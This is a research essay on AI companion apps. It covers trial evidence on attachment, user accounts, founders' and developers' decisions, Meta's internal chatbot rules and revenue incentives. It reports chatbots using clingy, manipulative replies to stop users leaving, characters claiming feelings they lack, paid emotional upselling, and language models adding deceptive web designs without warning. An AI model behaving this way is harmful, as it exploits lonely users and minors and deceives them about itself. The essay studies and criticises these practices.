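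Isolated people may also have the most to gain. Dunn, senior author on the student trial, suggests that companions could be valuable for people who have fewer chances than students to meet others, such as the elderly. It is reasonably well established that isolated heavy users are often doing badly, but it is still unclear whether the companion makes them worse. The answer may differ between an 80-year-old widower and a student who has stopped going to parties.

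Even less is known about children. Several of the deaths alleged in lawsuits are of teenagers, but none of these trials was designed to study minors. In Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026), 77% of teenagers aged 13 to 18 rejected the idea that AI companions can feel, while 56% believed that they can think or understand. These answers don't show how a companion affects a teenager in a crisis.

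### How much comes from the design

To blame a design for harm, one needs to know what would have happened to the same people with a different design. Kirk and colleagues come closest to answering this, because they changed only the chatbot's manner. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity, and adjusted its strength. This let them vary the chatbot from cold and formal to one that joked, disclosed things about itself, and claimed emotions and experiences it had never had.

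Participants did not choose their version, so differences between the groups are effects of the design. On 100-point scales, the relationship-seeking versions increased sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points, the feeling of being understood by 10, and the wish for AI companionship by 6. They also increased belief that AI is really conscious by 5 points, an effect that did not appear after a single conversation. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, but the increase is direct evidence that a month with a humanlike character can change people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious.

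The warm versions became less appealing as attachment grew. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Companies that choose models based on a single conversation, or a seven-day test like Meta's, will therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm character after a month.

Attachment peaked when the vector was at half strength, and the most relationship-seeking version put some people off. A company that wants attached customers therefore has no reason to make its character as relationship-seeking as possible. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway to the peak in attachment.

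About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency forming. One extra person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern is much milder than what most people mean by dependence, and it didn't come with worse mental health, but one extra case for every 23 users would still be a lot of people in a product with millions of users.

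The topic of conversation mattered about as much as the chatbot's manner. Kirk and colleagues assigned some people to discuss personal and emotional matters and others to discuss British politics. Emotional conversations raised reliance on the AI by 9 points and the wish for future companionship by 7.5 points. When a warm chatbot was combined with emotional topics, there was one extra case of the dependency pattern for every 11 people, rather than every 23. Outside a trial, users pick the topic, so some of the responsibility for the effect seems to shift to them. But companion products exist to invite emotional conversations, and they influence the topic when a character asks how the user is really feeling.

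Some design choices seem to matter much less. In the ChatGPT trial, an engaging voice had no significant effect compared with a neutral one. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot that remembered earlier chats. Participants noticed the memory, but it had little effect on attachment. What the character claims about itself and the relationship may matter more than its voice or how much it remembers, at least in the first month.

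The farewell experiments also varied the design, and showed that a manipulative reply to a goodbye keeps people chatting a little longer. Since heavy users do worse, such designs may make people lonelier by increasing use. However, the evidence that more use makes people lonelier is only correlational, and the experiments found an extra minute of chat, which is far less than an extra hour every day. None of these studies took people with long-standing companions and gave half of them a version without the clingy behavior. The current evidence supports blaming design for some of the attachment, but it is too weak to say how much of heavy users' loneliness or distress comes from the design and how much they brought with them.

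### What users say

The Autonomy Institute's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a think-tank report on young people in the UK, cites studies warning that companions can foster emotional dependency and addiction. But "dependency" can mean anything from missing a nightly chat to being unable to stop, and people can also depend on things that are good for them.

Many users say the products help. De Freitas and his colleagues collected over 14,000 App Store reviews of Replika for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Nearly a fifth mentioned loneliness, and 89% of those were positive, compared with 64% of the others. Reviews are a poor sample because they omit people who quietly gave up or became too unhappy to write one. Still, it would be strange to dismiss thousands of people who say they feel better.

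The 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed also had specific reasons for wanting their AI companions. Eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD, and said this was a key reason the relationship worked for them. About half described past trauma, such as losing someone they loved. Five had human partners, four of whom knew about the AI.

These communities objected to the word "user" because they felt it belittled their relationships, so Lee and colleagues wrote "individuals" instead. The communities were not simply confused about what they were talking to. When survey questions about humanlike qualities raised concerns about implying that AI is conscious, the researchers removed those questions from the versions posted in two of the forums.

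A serious argument against treating adults who use AI companions as victims is that they know their own lives and many have tried the alternatives. A researcher who explains away every good report as a symptom of manipulation also makes her theory impossible to refute. The month-long trial gives this argument some support. About 59% of participants liked their AI more over time, including 45% who also came to want it more.

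The argument has limits because people recruited from forums about loving an AI are mostly people for whom it is going well, or who at least have not left. The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less also show that continued use doesn't prove enjoyment. Adults can be right that a companion helps them and still be paying for a product that manipulates them when they try to log off.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, try to explain why some people flourish and others suffer. They interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community who were in romantic relationships with AI, and concluded that a companion intensifies the emotional state a person is already in. Someone recovering from a bad relationship may gain confidence, while someone withdrawing from the world may withdraw further. This explanation fits the interviews, but it would fit almost any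 outcome, because one can always look back and find a state that the companion might have amplified. Even if it is right, the makers are still partly responsible when a product makes a bad situation worse, because its design is part of the cause.

### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

Harm is much easier to trace to a company's decision when it follows a sudden product change. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed its erotic role-play features. Pang and colleagues describe how users grieved as if they had lost a human partner, and how moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit pinned suicide hotline numbers. The distress began just after the removal, among people who already used the product, so their choice to have a companion can't explain why they became upset that week.

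Model changes also affect people whose companion runs on a general assistant. Lee and colleagues began their research after seeing the backlash in companion communities when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and they found that interview questions about model changes needed particular care. A woman in the study by Pang and colleagues, four months into her relationship, feared losing her partner to a platform "forever revising the terms of our belonging".

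We can't tell from forum posts how many customers were devastated. But the trial by Kirk and colleagues found a weaker form of the reaction among ordinary people who spent only a few minutes a day with a chatbot they had not chosen. Sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. When offered the chance to say goodbye, which would take some extra time, 44% accepted. Their odds of accepting were about twice those of people who had talked to the AI only once.

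Companies may need to remove a feature that users love. Many people mourned GPT-4o despite its record of sycophancy. Replika restored erotic role-play for existing users after the backlash in 2023. That spared the people who were already attached, but it also brought back whatever problem had led the company to remove the feature.

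## What designers and founders believe and decide

People at Replika decided to remove erotic role-play and later to restore it. The belief-based account of manipulative design starts from decisions like these. The strongest version of this account holds that someone with identifiable convictions chose each important feature, even if nobody wrote the individual replies. It also holds that this person could have chosen differently and still had a product. Flourish did not plead with users to stay when they left. Its example suggests that other choices are possible, at least for a company with a different business model.

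A founder's beliefs can lead to deceptive design even when she means no harm. For example, she may build a character that claims to miss people because she thinks lonely people need to be missed. Her beliefs help explain the design if a different founder, under the same commercial pressure, would have built something else. This is hard to check at a large company, where managers, lawyers and a board may all have influenced a feature, and easier at a company with one employee.

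### Four small developers

For the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), reporter Effie Webb spoke to four people who launched companion or role-play platforms. Noé Campo built Seewa AI in three weeks and runs it alone from Paris. Minh Luong ran OpenCharacter alone from London until he sold it. Dennis Colley launched HereHaven from Canada in January 2026, and Rudolf Fancsiki runs AICHIKI from Romania with his wife.

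Campo reads his users' conversations and has concluded that some of them get attached, though he "wouldn't say addicted". He also built a system that emails people who haven't replied for several days, with a message based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Campo decided to send these emails, whereas a clingy farewell in a chat may have no human author. He knew that users became attached and wrote software that appeals to that attachment to bring them back. That probably counts as manipulation even on Noggle's account, which requires an intention.

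Campo said of Seewa's paywall, "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible." Seewa gives users ten free messages a day and charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month for more. Users can choose a custom character's physical traits for free, but they see the paywall only when they press "create". He called this "very capitalist". Colley, by contrast, gives HereHaven's users unlimited free messages and charges for longer replies, more personas and several simultaneous chats with the same character.

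Two tiny companies launched within a few months of each other, and their founders put the paywall in different places. This is the best evidence in the interviews that founders have real choices, but it is modest, because unlimited messages also help attract customers and nothing suggests that Colley offered them on principle. Still, Campo can hardly blame financial pressure from above, since he had no manager and there is no sign of an investor. Campo's Seewa had nearly 400 users and brought in roughly $100 a month, which at his prices means between four and eight subscribers.

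The sharpest conflict between a developer's words and his product is over privacy on Seewa. The site tells users that "All conversations are encrypted" and that whatever happens with a companion stays between the two of them. But Campo, its developer, can open every chat and uploaded photo, and about a third of the photos are tagged "intimate". He told Webb that it was "scary how much people trust websites" and that he needed to encrypt everything as soon as possible. He may always have meant to make the promise true, but he left it on the site knowing that it was false and that people were relying on it.

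Reading users' chats can be justified, because moderation requires somebody to read some of them. Fancsiki and his wife personally review the messages that AICHIKI flags. Luong read many of OpenCharacter's logs and found what people were using the platform for "quite disturbing". He said that most chats were romantic or sexual role-play and that the users were "on the younger side". Yet OpenCharacter collected no data on age, and it let users connect their own AI models, including ones without safety guardrails.

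Colley put the age of HereHaven's core users at "16 to 25, give or take", a range that includes minors. He was openly trying to attract people leaving Character.AI, which had restricted teenagers' access after several lawsuits, and said "You'd be stupid not to". Fancsiki was stricter and called developers who drop their guardrails for money irresponsible. He had raised AICHIKI's declared minimum age from 13 to 16, and later required users to present any character they create as at least 16. Users can easily lie about their age, but he opposed stronger verification because he thought it would only drive them away. He seems to have acted on his convictions only when doing so would not lose him many customers.

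The four developers who agreed to talk to a journalist are not a representative sample, and those with more to hide probably declined. But their candour makes them more credible than most founders. One called his own paywall "very capitalist", a description unlikely to help sell subscriptions.

### The founder of Replika

In *Replika is building your next friend*, a late 2024 interview on the podcast Masters of Scale, Replika founder Eugenia Kuyda traces the app to the death of her best friend, Roman, who was hit by a car. She was already working on conversational AI, so she used his old text messages to build a chatbot that wrote like him. Talking to it helped her grieve. Strangers who tried it confided in it too, and she decided to build a friend that could make other people feel as accepted as Roman had made her feel.

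Replika supports the belief-based account of why founders build companion apps. Kuyda, its founder, said that the technology barely existed when she started, and that she would count the app a success if one person told the company it had changed their life. Revenue alone doesn't explain why someone would build Replika under those conditions. But her beliefs didn't determine what it became. She expected friendships and something like a journal, and thought it "completely out of the question" that users would fall in love.

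In the same interview, Kuyda said that a companion designed to hold people's attention or make them buy things could only go in "a pretty bad direction", and that anyone who talks to one person all day is probably in an unhealthy relationship. She wanted companions to promote "human flourishing" instead, which includes purpose, health and close friendships. Such a companion might notice that the user hadn't spoken to a friend for months and suggest writing to them. Kuyda defended subscriptions because a user who pays is not the product, and she hoped eventually to let people pay whatever they thought the help was worth.

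She also restricted Replika to adults, arguing that nobody yet knew how AI companions affect children. That decision turns away customers, so it is better evidence of her convictions than a speech about flourishing, provided the company enforces the rule.

The host, Rana el Kaliouby, spoke as if flourishing were already Replika's main measure of success, but Kuyda had described it as a metric that someone needed to create. Kuyda said that the company constantly runs several models to find the best combination, but did not explain what "best" meant. If it meant longer conversations or more subscriptions, her views on flourishing had little influence on which models the company chose for users.

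El Kaliouby's own experience of the app was mixed. She asked for a friend modelled on the fictional detective Nancy Drew and got a blonde in what looked like a red bathing suit, who soon sent a voice note about how intimate the conversation felt. When she asked how the company judges the right tone, Kuyda talked about plans for more realistic avatars. But the character did say goodbye without the manipulation that De Freitas and colleagues object to. When el Kaliouby mentioned that she had to get ready for a dinner, it told her to go so that she wouldn't be late.

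Kuyda's view that a companion shouldn't aim to make people buy things is hard to reconcile with the avatar that Rauh and colleagues found on Replika's payment screen about a year later. She may have seen no conflict, or other people may have designed that screen. An interview with a founder can't show which, and it also gives the founder a chance to promote the product.

### Meta's chatbot rules

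Internal documents are usually better evidence than interviews because companies don't write them for the public. In August 2025, Reuters reported on Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of guidance for staff and contractors on which chatbot replies to treat as acceptable. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* carries Reuters' account. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

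A rule with an age limit is deliberate, since someone must have thought about where to set the limit. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". That is hard to reconcile with the approvals, although the document was long and many of the approvers may never have read those passages. The document also stated that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so it is evidence of what Meta would tolerate rather than what it wanted.

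The removal supports the belief-based account. Meta dropped the permission within weeks of a reporter's questions, while its shareholders and competitors stayed the same. The company evidently didn't need this rule to survive, whatever pressure it was under.

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. They allegedly show that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off.

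Stone called the state's portrayal inaccurate and selective, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026) notes that New Mexico has since won a jury trial against Meta under consumer protection law. A verdict against the platform doesn't establish what Zuckerberg believed about chatbots, however. In early 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built parental controls, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Teen Access to AI Characters*.

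If the state's account is right, people at Meta wanted different things even though they faced the same market, and Zuckerberg's view prevailed. A defender of the structural account could argue that their jobs explain the disagreement just as well as their convictions do, since safety staff are paid to worry about safety and a chief executive is paid to worry about growth. But a chief executive's job still leaves room for different decisions. Zuckerberg did draw a line at explicit chats, and Meta later adopted the parental controls he had allegedly turned down.

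### Telling belief from indifference and exploitation

The same screen may come from a founder who sincerely believes in the feature, one who doesn't care what it does to people, or one who knowingly exploits them. To tell these founders apart, an investigator has to look at what they measured and what they did with the results.

Someone who sincerely believes that a companion helps people has a reason to find out whether it does. The best evidence of sincerity would be that a company tracked its users' loneliness or friendships and gave up a profitable feature when those measures got worse. An indifferent company would have plenty of data on conversation length and sales but no record of anyone asking how the users were doing. Showing knowing exploitation would require a message or test result showing that someone knew a feature harmed or misled users, followed by a decision to keep it because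 it was profitable.

Such records exist at large companies, but outsiders rarely see them. After the Reuters report, US senator Josh Hawley demanded some from Meta in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025). He asked for every draft, redline and final version of the standards, along with enforcement playbooks and lists of known gaps, to learn "who approved these policies". The drafts matter most for judging what people at Meta believed, because they could show whether anyone objected to the passage on children and who overruled them.

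By these tests, Campo's promise of encryption was knowing deception, at least by the time he spoke to Webb. His emails are close to knowing exploitation, though he may think users enjoy them. Luong's conduct looks more like indifference, since he had reason to think his users were young and didn't find out how young. That reading is generous, because he may have found it convenient not to know. Kuyda's belief in companionship seems sincere, but in the interview she offered no measurements to show that Replika's users were flourishing.

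As a partial remedy, Kuyda herself suggested pushing companies to state their companion's main goal and how they make money from it. Investigators could then at least compare the stated goal with the product.

### Designers who see nothing to judge

Designers may have added many human-like features without considering whether they were deceptive. Babel and colleagues argue that people who design robots and AI often regard humanlikeness as an aesthetic or "nice to have" feature and don't consider its effect on users. This is an argument rather than a finding, but interviews with people in the industry make it believable.

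Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 30 American tech workers for *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*. The participants meant very different things by "humanlike", from fluent conversation and apologies to jokes and even the comma errors that people often make. Most had little guidance from their employers. One engineer doubted that anyone could write guidelines, asking, "how can you even define what it is to be human?"

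People's concerns depended on their jobs. Policy analysts made 27 of the 35 comments about abuse and fraud, whereas engineers mostly treated humanlikeness as one part of a model's quality. Díaz and colleagues point out that engineers also usually design and run the tests of AI systems. A reply in which a character claims to have had a hard day could therefore score well for sounding natural, and nobody involved would be responsible for checking whether the claim is true.

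These focus groups took place in late 2023, and only four participants worked on training models. They are weaker evidence about companion companies, whose main selling point is the chatbot's resemblance to a person. Nomi's makers must have chosen to advertise "a Soul", whereas a designer of spreadsheet software might make its chatbot express feelings without thinking about it.

Research on ordinary websites and apps gives a better idea of how designers justify dark patterns to themselves. In *Deceptive Patterns*, Silvennoinen, Havinen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 designers in Finland about six kinds of dark pattern, such as nagging and hiding costs. Eleven had never used any of them. The researchers asked the designers when such patterns might be acceptable and, separately, why they had used them, then grouped the reasons they gave.

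| Type of reason | When it might be acceptable (158 reasons) | Why they had used it (68 reasons) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the user | 44% | 26% |
| Design, such as simplifying a page | 30% | 31% |
| Business | 25% | 43% |

When designers spoke in general terms, they thought mostly of helping users, for example by forcing a security update. When they explained what they had actually done, they gave mainly business reasons. One respondent used nagging because competitors did, "even though it does feel like cheating deep down". Another had promoted a feature by showing how many people used it when the numbers "weren't that optimistic". The sample is small and came through the researchers' professional networks, but the difference suggests that designers' general principles are not a reliable guide to their work.

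Two thirds of the designers in the Finnish survey rated their influence over design decisions at 6 or 7 out of 7. Others reported pressure from product owners and clients, and half worked for companies with no policy on deceptive patterns. *Ethical Tensions in UX Design* (Sánchez Chamorro, Bongard-Blanchy and Koenig, 2023) also found that professionals put users first in principle but felt constrained by their circumstances. The high influence ratings are compatible with these constraints because the survey asked about design decisions in a recent project, and a designer can control the design of a cancellation page but have no say in how many cancellations the company will accept.

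Academics have still been quick to blame designers. In *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns*, Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää examined four of the most cited papers in the field and found that each described designers as acting with malicious intent, though empirical evidence about intent is scarce. They give the example of a workshop description that says designers create deceptive patterns intentionally and cites three studies, none of which had examined designers' intent. They also note that "designer" may refer to one employee, a whole team or anyone responsible for the product. The belief-based account concerns the beliefs of whoever could approve or reject the feature, and at most companies that person is not the one who designed it.

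Deceptive designs sometimes end up in products without anyone choosing them. Zinke-Wehlmann's *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents* reviews 28 studies, including one in which researchers gave language models neutral instructions to build websites. The websites consistently contained at least one deceptive design, such as an obscured way to opt out, and the models gave no warning. A solo developer who has an AI write his sign-up page could publish a deceptive design unintentionally, though he would still be the only person who could notice and remove it.

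### How much beliefs explain

Designers' and founders' beliefs help explain some differences between products, such as why Replika excludes minors while OpenCharacter didn't ask users' ages, and why Meta kept a rule about children in its standards until a reporter called. Beliefs explain less well what the products have in common. Kuyda was grieving for a friend, while Campo was looking for customers on a list of more than 40 Reddit pages. Yet Replika's diary describes the character's life while the user is away, and Seewa's emails tell users that their companion misses them. Since such different motives led to such similar features, something besides motive probably shaped those features.

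Good intentions also give users only limited protection. Kuyda said that most of the tech founders she had met had "amazing intentions" and that bad actors were not the main threat. If she is right, replacing founders with kinder ones won't change much. A founder who is sure her product relieves loneliness may even find it easier to approve a character that begs people to stay, because she thinks staying is good for them.

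Resisting the temptation to exploit users' attachment takes continual effort. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) was co-written by someone who is turning a personal AI agent into a commercial product and promises not to make money from the attachment people form to it. The paper calls this "a continuous discipline", which no type of product provides automatically. That supports the view that makers can choose not to exploit attachment. It also suggests that they have to make the same choice again with every new feature, since a single feature can exploit users.

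Several of the Bureau's developers described that temptation. Luong said that "all the incentives" favour designs that keep people in an app longer. His average user spent about 30 minutes a day on OpenCharacter, and the heaviest 1% spent three to four hours. Blaming incentives is a convenient way for him to explain his own decisions, and nobody forced him to build the platform. But he grew uncomfortable with the industry and couldn't imagine staying in it for years. He sold OpenCharacter, which he says now has about 100,000 users, to an undisclosed buyer.

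## How revenue, investors and rivals shape the product

Luong blamed "all the incentives", which is the structural account in brief. If that account is right, replacing the founders would change little. Muldoon and Parke argue that people turn to an AI companion to relieve loneliness, but its maker can profit when the loneliness lasts. They call this the "engagement-wellbeing paradox".

### The argument step by step

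In its strongest form, the argument runs like this:

1. People come to companion products for company, and many of them are lonely.
2. The company earns money only while they keep using the product. Nobody pays it for a customer who has made friends and left.
3. Attachment keeps people using the product, whether or not it does them good.
4. The company can measure what keeps people and change its characters, screens and prices accordingly.
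5. Companies that keep more of their users can spend more on finding new ones and attract investors more easily, so they outgrow companies that hold back.

If all this is true, the products that survive will be the ones that hold on to lonely people, whatever their founders believed.

Muldoon and Parke focus on loneliness and attachment. They think cuts in mental health services and community life have left people with unmet needs, which companies are eager to fill. They also reproduce advertisements in which, on their reading, Replika's maker targeted lonely men and people with childhood trauma. They mention competition only briefly, but the argument depends on it, because without rivals a founder with scruples could let users leave and earn a little less.

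A companion AI company can serve its users well even though it earns nothing from customers who no longer need it. Physiotherapists who charge by the visit also earn more if a patient's back pain lasts, but most still try to cure it. Muldoon and Parke accept that the interests of company and user partly coincide, because people pay for things they value. Their interests conflict when the company can keep users longer by deepening an attachment that is bad for them.

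The trials so far have found brief relief from loneliness and no clear harm on average. But relief that wears off by the next day is close to ideal commercially, whether or not anyone planned it, because it gives users a reason to return.

Dating sites had a similar problem before companion AI existed, since a site can lose two customers when it makes a successful match. Chen and Hiniker describe how Match Group, a dating company, used teasers like "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them subscriptions, until the US Federal Trade Commission restricted the practice. These teasers worked much like a companion character saying it misses the user, though different people created them without a language model. This is some evidence that the business matters more than the founder, though it comes from only one company.

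### What each way of charging rewards

Companion companies charge in several ways, and most combine them. The methods reward different behaviour.

| Source of income | The company earns more when the user | An extra message |
|---|---|---|
| Flat monthly subscription | does not cancel | costs computing power and earns nothing directly |
| Payment by the minute, or for messages beyond a limit | keeps talking | earns money |
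| Gifts, images and in-app currency | wants something from or for the character | costs a little and gives another chance to sell |
| Advertising | keeps looking at the screen | makes room for another advertisement |

Charging by the minute gives the company the strongest reason to prolong a conversation. An essay by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2023) describes CarynAI, a voice chatbot modelled on the influencer Caryn Marjorie. It cost $1 a minute and brought in $72,000 in its first week. At that price, the company loses $10 if the chatbot ends a conversation ten minutes early. A daily limit on free messages creates a weaker form of the same incentive, so the company could make money from the quarrels one of Chen and Hiniker's participants had with her AI boyfriend.

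Companies that sell extras have an incentive to stir strong feelings just before asking users to pay. Muldoon and Parke describe "emotional upselling loops", in which a company deepens a user's attachment and then charges for the next step. Users have received locked voice messages with the text "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time", and had to pay to listen. Muldoon and Parke also cite a study that found about 800 Replika reviews reporting unsolicited sexual content. Where sexual content is a paid feature, an unwanted advance can also advertise it, though the reviews can't show whether anyone intended that.

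Muldoon and Parke treat advertising mostly as a future possibility. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about 3 cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and could earn five times as much with social media-style advertising.

Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, already earn more from advertising than from user payments. In the draft prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing, MiniMax reports that the two apps earned $11.2 million from advertising in the first nine months of 2025, compared with $6.6 million from subscriptions and $1.0 million from in-app top-ups. About 20 million people used the apps in an average month, and 1.4 million paid for something at least once during the period.

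This works out at about $5.40 per paying user over the nine months, against 56 cents of advertising income per monthly user. Each paying user brought in far more, but there were so many other users that most of the money came from advertisers. MiniMax earns advertising income when someone views or clicks on an advertisement, and it expects this income to keep contributing as "engagement levels expand". A longer conversation on Talkie can therefore make money even if the user never buys anything.

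### What a small fall in churn is worth

Churn is the share of customers who leave in a given period. Suppose a subscriber brings in a margin of $m$ dollars a month, and a share $c$ of subscribers cancels each month. A new subscriber certainly makes the first payment, makes the second with probability $1-c$, the third with probability $(1-c)^2$, and so on. Her expected value to the company is therefore

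$$V = m\left(1 + (1-c) + (1-c)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{m}{c}$$

In an invented example, an app charges $15 a month and spends $4 of that on app-store fees and other costs. An hour of chat costs 5 cents in computing power, and the average subscriber chats for 20 hours a month, which costs $1. That leaves a margin of $10.

| Invented case | Monthly margin | Monthly churn | Value of a subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
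| Starting point | $10 | 10% | $100 |
| Fewer people cancel | $10 | 9% | $111 |
| People chat twice as long | $9 | 10% | $90 |
| People chat twice as long and fewer cancel | $9 | 9% | $100 |

Suppose a companion app earns $10 a month from each subscriber and spends $105 on advertising to win one. If 10% of subscribers leave each month, the average subscriber brings in $100, and the company loses $5 on each. If a slightly clingier character cuts that rate to 9%, the average subscriber brings in about $111, or 11% more, and the company makes $6. It could then afford advertising that a rival with a more restrained character could not. In this way, competition might put more scrupulous companies at a disadvantage even if users never compare the two products.

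The lower rows show the opposite pressure. Under a flat subscription, persuading a user to chat for 20 more hours a month costs the company a dollar, and it breaks even only if churn also falls to 9%. The most profitable subscriber is devoted to her companion but doesn't write to it much. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore has good reason to discourage cancellations, but much less reason to prolong chats.

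Longer conversations and lower churn do not always go together, as Chai's 30-day test showed.

Computing costs are a serious restraint on these companies, but the restraint weakens as models become cheaper to run. MiniMax reports that its cost of sales fell from 124.7% of revenue in 2023 to 76.7% in the first nine months of 2025, and that running its models made up more than 90% of that cost in each full year it reported. The figures cover the whole company, including a video generator, so they may overstate the cost of Talkie's text.

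The formula assumes that subscribers are equally likely to cancel in every month, whereas many people try an app once and never return. MiniMax counted 51 million new users of Talkie and Xingye in those nine months, more than twice the apps' average number of monthly users. Most users evidently find it easy to leave. That is reassuring about the average user, but it also means the company has a great deal to gain from any trick that keeps people from leaving.

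### What investors praised and measured

Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in Character.AI in March 2023, when the company had no revenue. Sarah Wang, a partner at the firm, joined the board. In *Investing in Character.AI*, her announcement of the deal, Wang (2023) praised a product that "captures and holds the consumer's attention" and reported that users spent an average of two hours a day on it. She predicted that the biggest winners in AI would include companies that feed user engagement back into their models. Chai's reward model is a simple example of this feedback.

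Wang seems to have liked the product for its own sake. She wrote that her AI life coach had finally got her to sleep more, and she quoted users who credited a character with keeping them in school. Her belief that companions help people was consistent with her firm's interest in engagement, so the announcement doesn't show what she would have done if the two had conflicted.

Three months later, an a16z essay described companions as a market. The firm wrote that romance was a natural place to start because of strong demand and "high willingness to pay", and that live calls and headsets would increase the time people spent with a companion and deepen the connection. The essay also mentioned the suicide hotline on the Replika forum as a glimpse of the app's "passionate user base", but did not discuss what a company owes to users who are that attached.

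The firm was open about the numbers it wanted from social apps in general. Kim (2023), in *Do You Have Lightning In a Bottle?*, set out these thresholds, among others:

| Measure | OK | Good | Great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users who open the app on a given day | 25% | 40% | 50% or more |
| New users who return on day 1 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| New users who return on day 7 | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| New users who return on day 30 | 20% | 25% | 30% |

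Bryan Kim, who co-wrote the essay on companions, had led growth at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. He invited founders with "great" numbers to get in touch. If an app kept 20% of new users to day 30, a relative increase like Chai's, about 30%, would raise that to 26%, from "OK" to slightly better than "good".

Kim did warn against using heavy notifications to "juice" early retention, because the effect tends to fade after a few weeks. That is a concern about the investment rather than the users, and none of his measures would show whether users were better off. An older guide to social apps by a16z (2020) headed its framework for time spent "Addiction + absorption". The heading may have been playful, but addiction would be a worrying goal for a product for lonely people.

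These documents show what investors admired, but they do not show an investor asking for a clingy farewell, a jealous character or a paywall. Wang's board seat gave her the chance to press for particular features, but she named none in her announcement, and board discussions are private. Minutes, emails or founders' pitch slides could show whether any investor did. Investors may not need to ask, because a founder who has read Kim's thresholds knows which numbers to improve before meeting them.

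Outside investment is a poor explanation for deceptive design across the industry. Replika's early backers included the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the venture firm Khosla Ventures. It raised far less than Character.AI but had the most dark patterns of the five apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2024) found that most of the 50 leading AI mobile apps had raised no outside funding, though only two of the 50 were companions. Seewa also appears to have had no investor.

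According to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, the online retailer Alibaba owned 13.7% of MiniMax, Talkie's owner, while the games company miHoYo owned 6.4% and Tencent 2.6%. miHoYo makes Genshin Impact, a game that earns money by selling random draws of characters, but its shareholding is not evidence that it shaped Talkie.

### Google's agreement with Character.AI

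In August 2024, Character.AI announced an agreement that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its language model technology. Google also rehired Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher who studied farewells), and hired part of their research team. Character.AI kept its product and most of its staff, received new funding, and planned to rely more on other companies' models. Press reports put Google's payment at about $2.7 billion and said the deal bought out the existing investors.

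The investors thus got their money back, with a large profit, about 17 months after Andreessen Horowitz's announcement. Google paid for a model and the people who could build the next one, and left the companion business where it was. This complicates the simplest structural story, in which investors make money only if lonely customers keep paying. Engagement still mattered, because users' conversations had helped to improve the model that Google licensed. But the investors' return did not depend on what happened to those users afterwards. (Whether Google shares legal responsibility for the product is a separate question, which families have raised in court.)

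The deal also offers weak evidence for the structural account, which holds that it doesn't matter who is in charge. A year after the founders left, De Freitas and colleagues reported that Character.AI's characters often manipulated users who said goodbye. But the new managers may simply have kept the old characters and models, which would also explain the finding.

### When Character.AI shut out teenagers

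In October 2025, after several lawsuits over alleged harm to young users, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by late November. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives, and small developers, including Colley, ready to supply them. Luong got his first 10,000 users by commenting on a few Reddit posts and paying a handful of TikTok influencers. He said people arrived from Character.AI communities "almost immediately", though some may have come for reasons unrelated to the ban.

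Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented a bereaved mother in a case against Character.AI, called the rush of smaller competitors "a race to the bottom". The Bureau's findings on such platforms included a popular character looking for a "perfect suicide partner". The episode shows that one company's rule protects people only while they use that company's product, and that rivals will advertise to the people it turns away.

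In a race to the bottom, however, companies lower their own standards because they are losing customers to rivals with lower ones. None of the four developers described relaxing a rule for this reason, and Fancsiki raised his app's minimum age. Meta, a much larger competitor, paused teenagers' access to its characters a few months after Character.AI's announcement. The companies most exposed to lawsuits and journalists moved towards more restriction.

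Permissive products were also common long before the ban. In Moore's ranking, based on data from January 2024, six of the eight leading companion websites called themselves "uncensored". The market had already split into stricter and laxer products, and some teenagers probably moved from one to the other.

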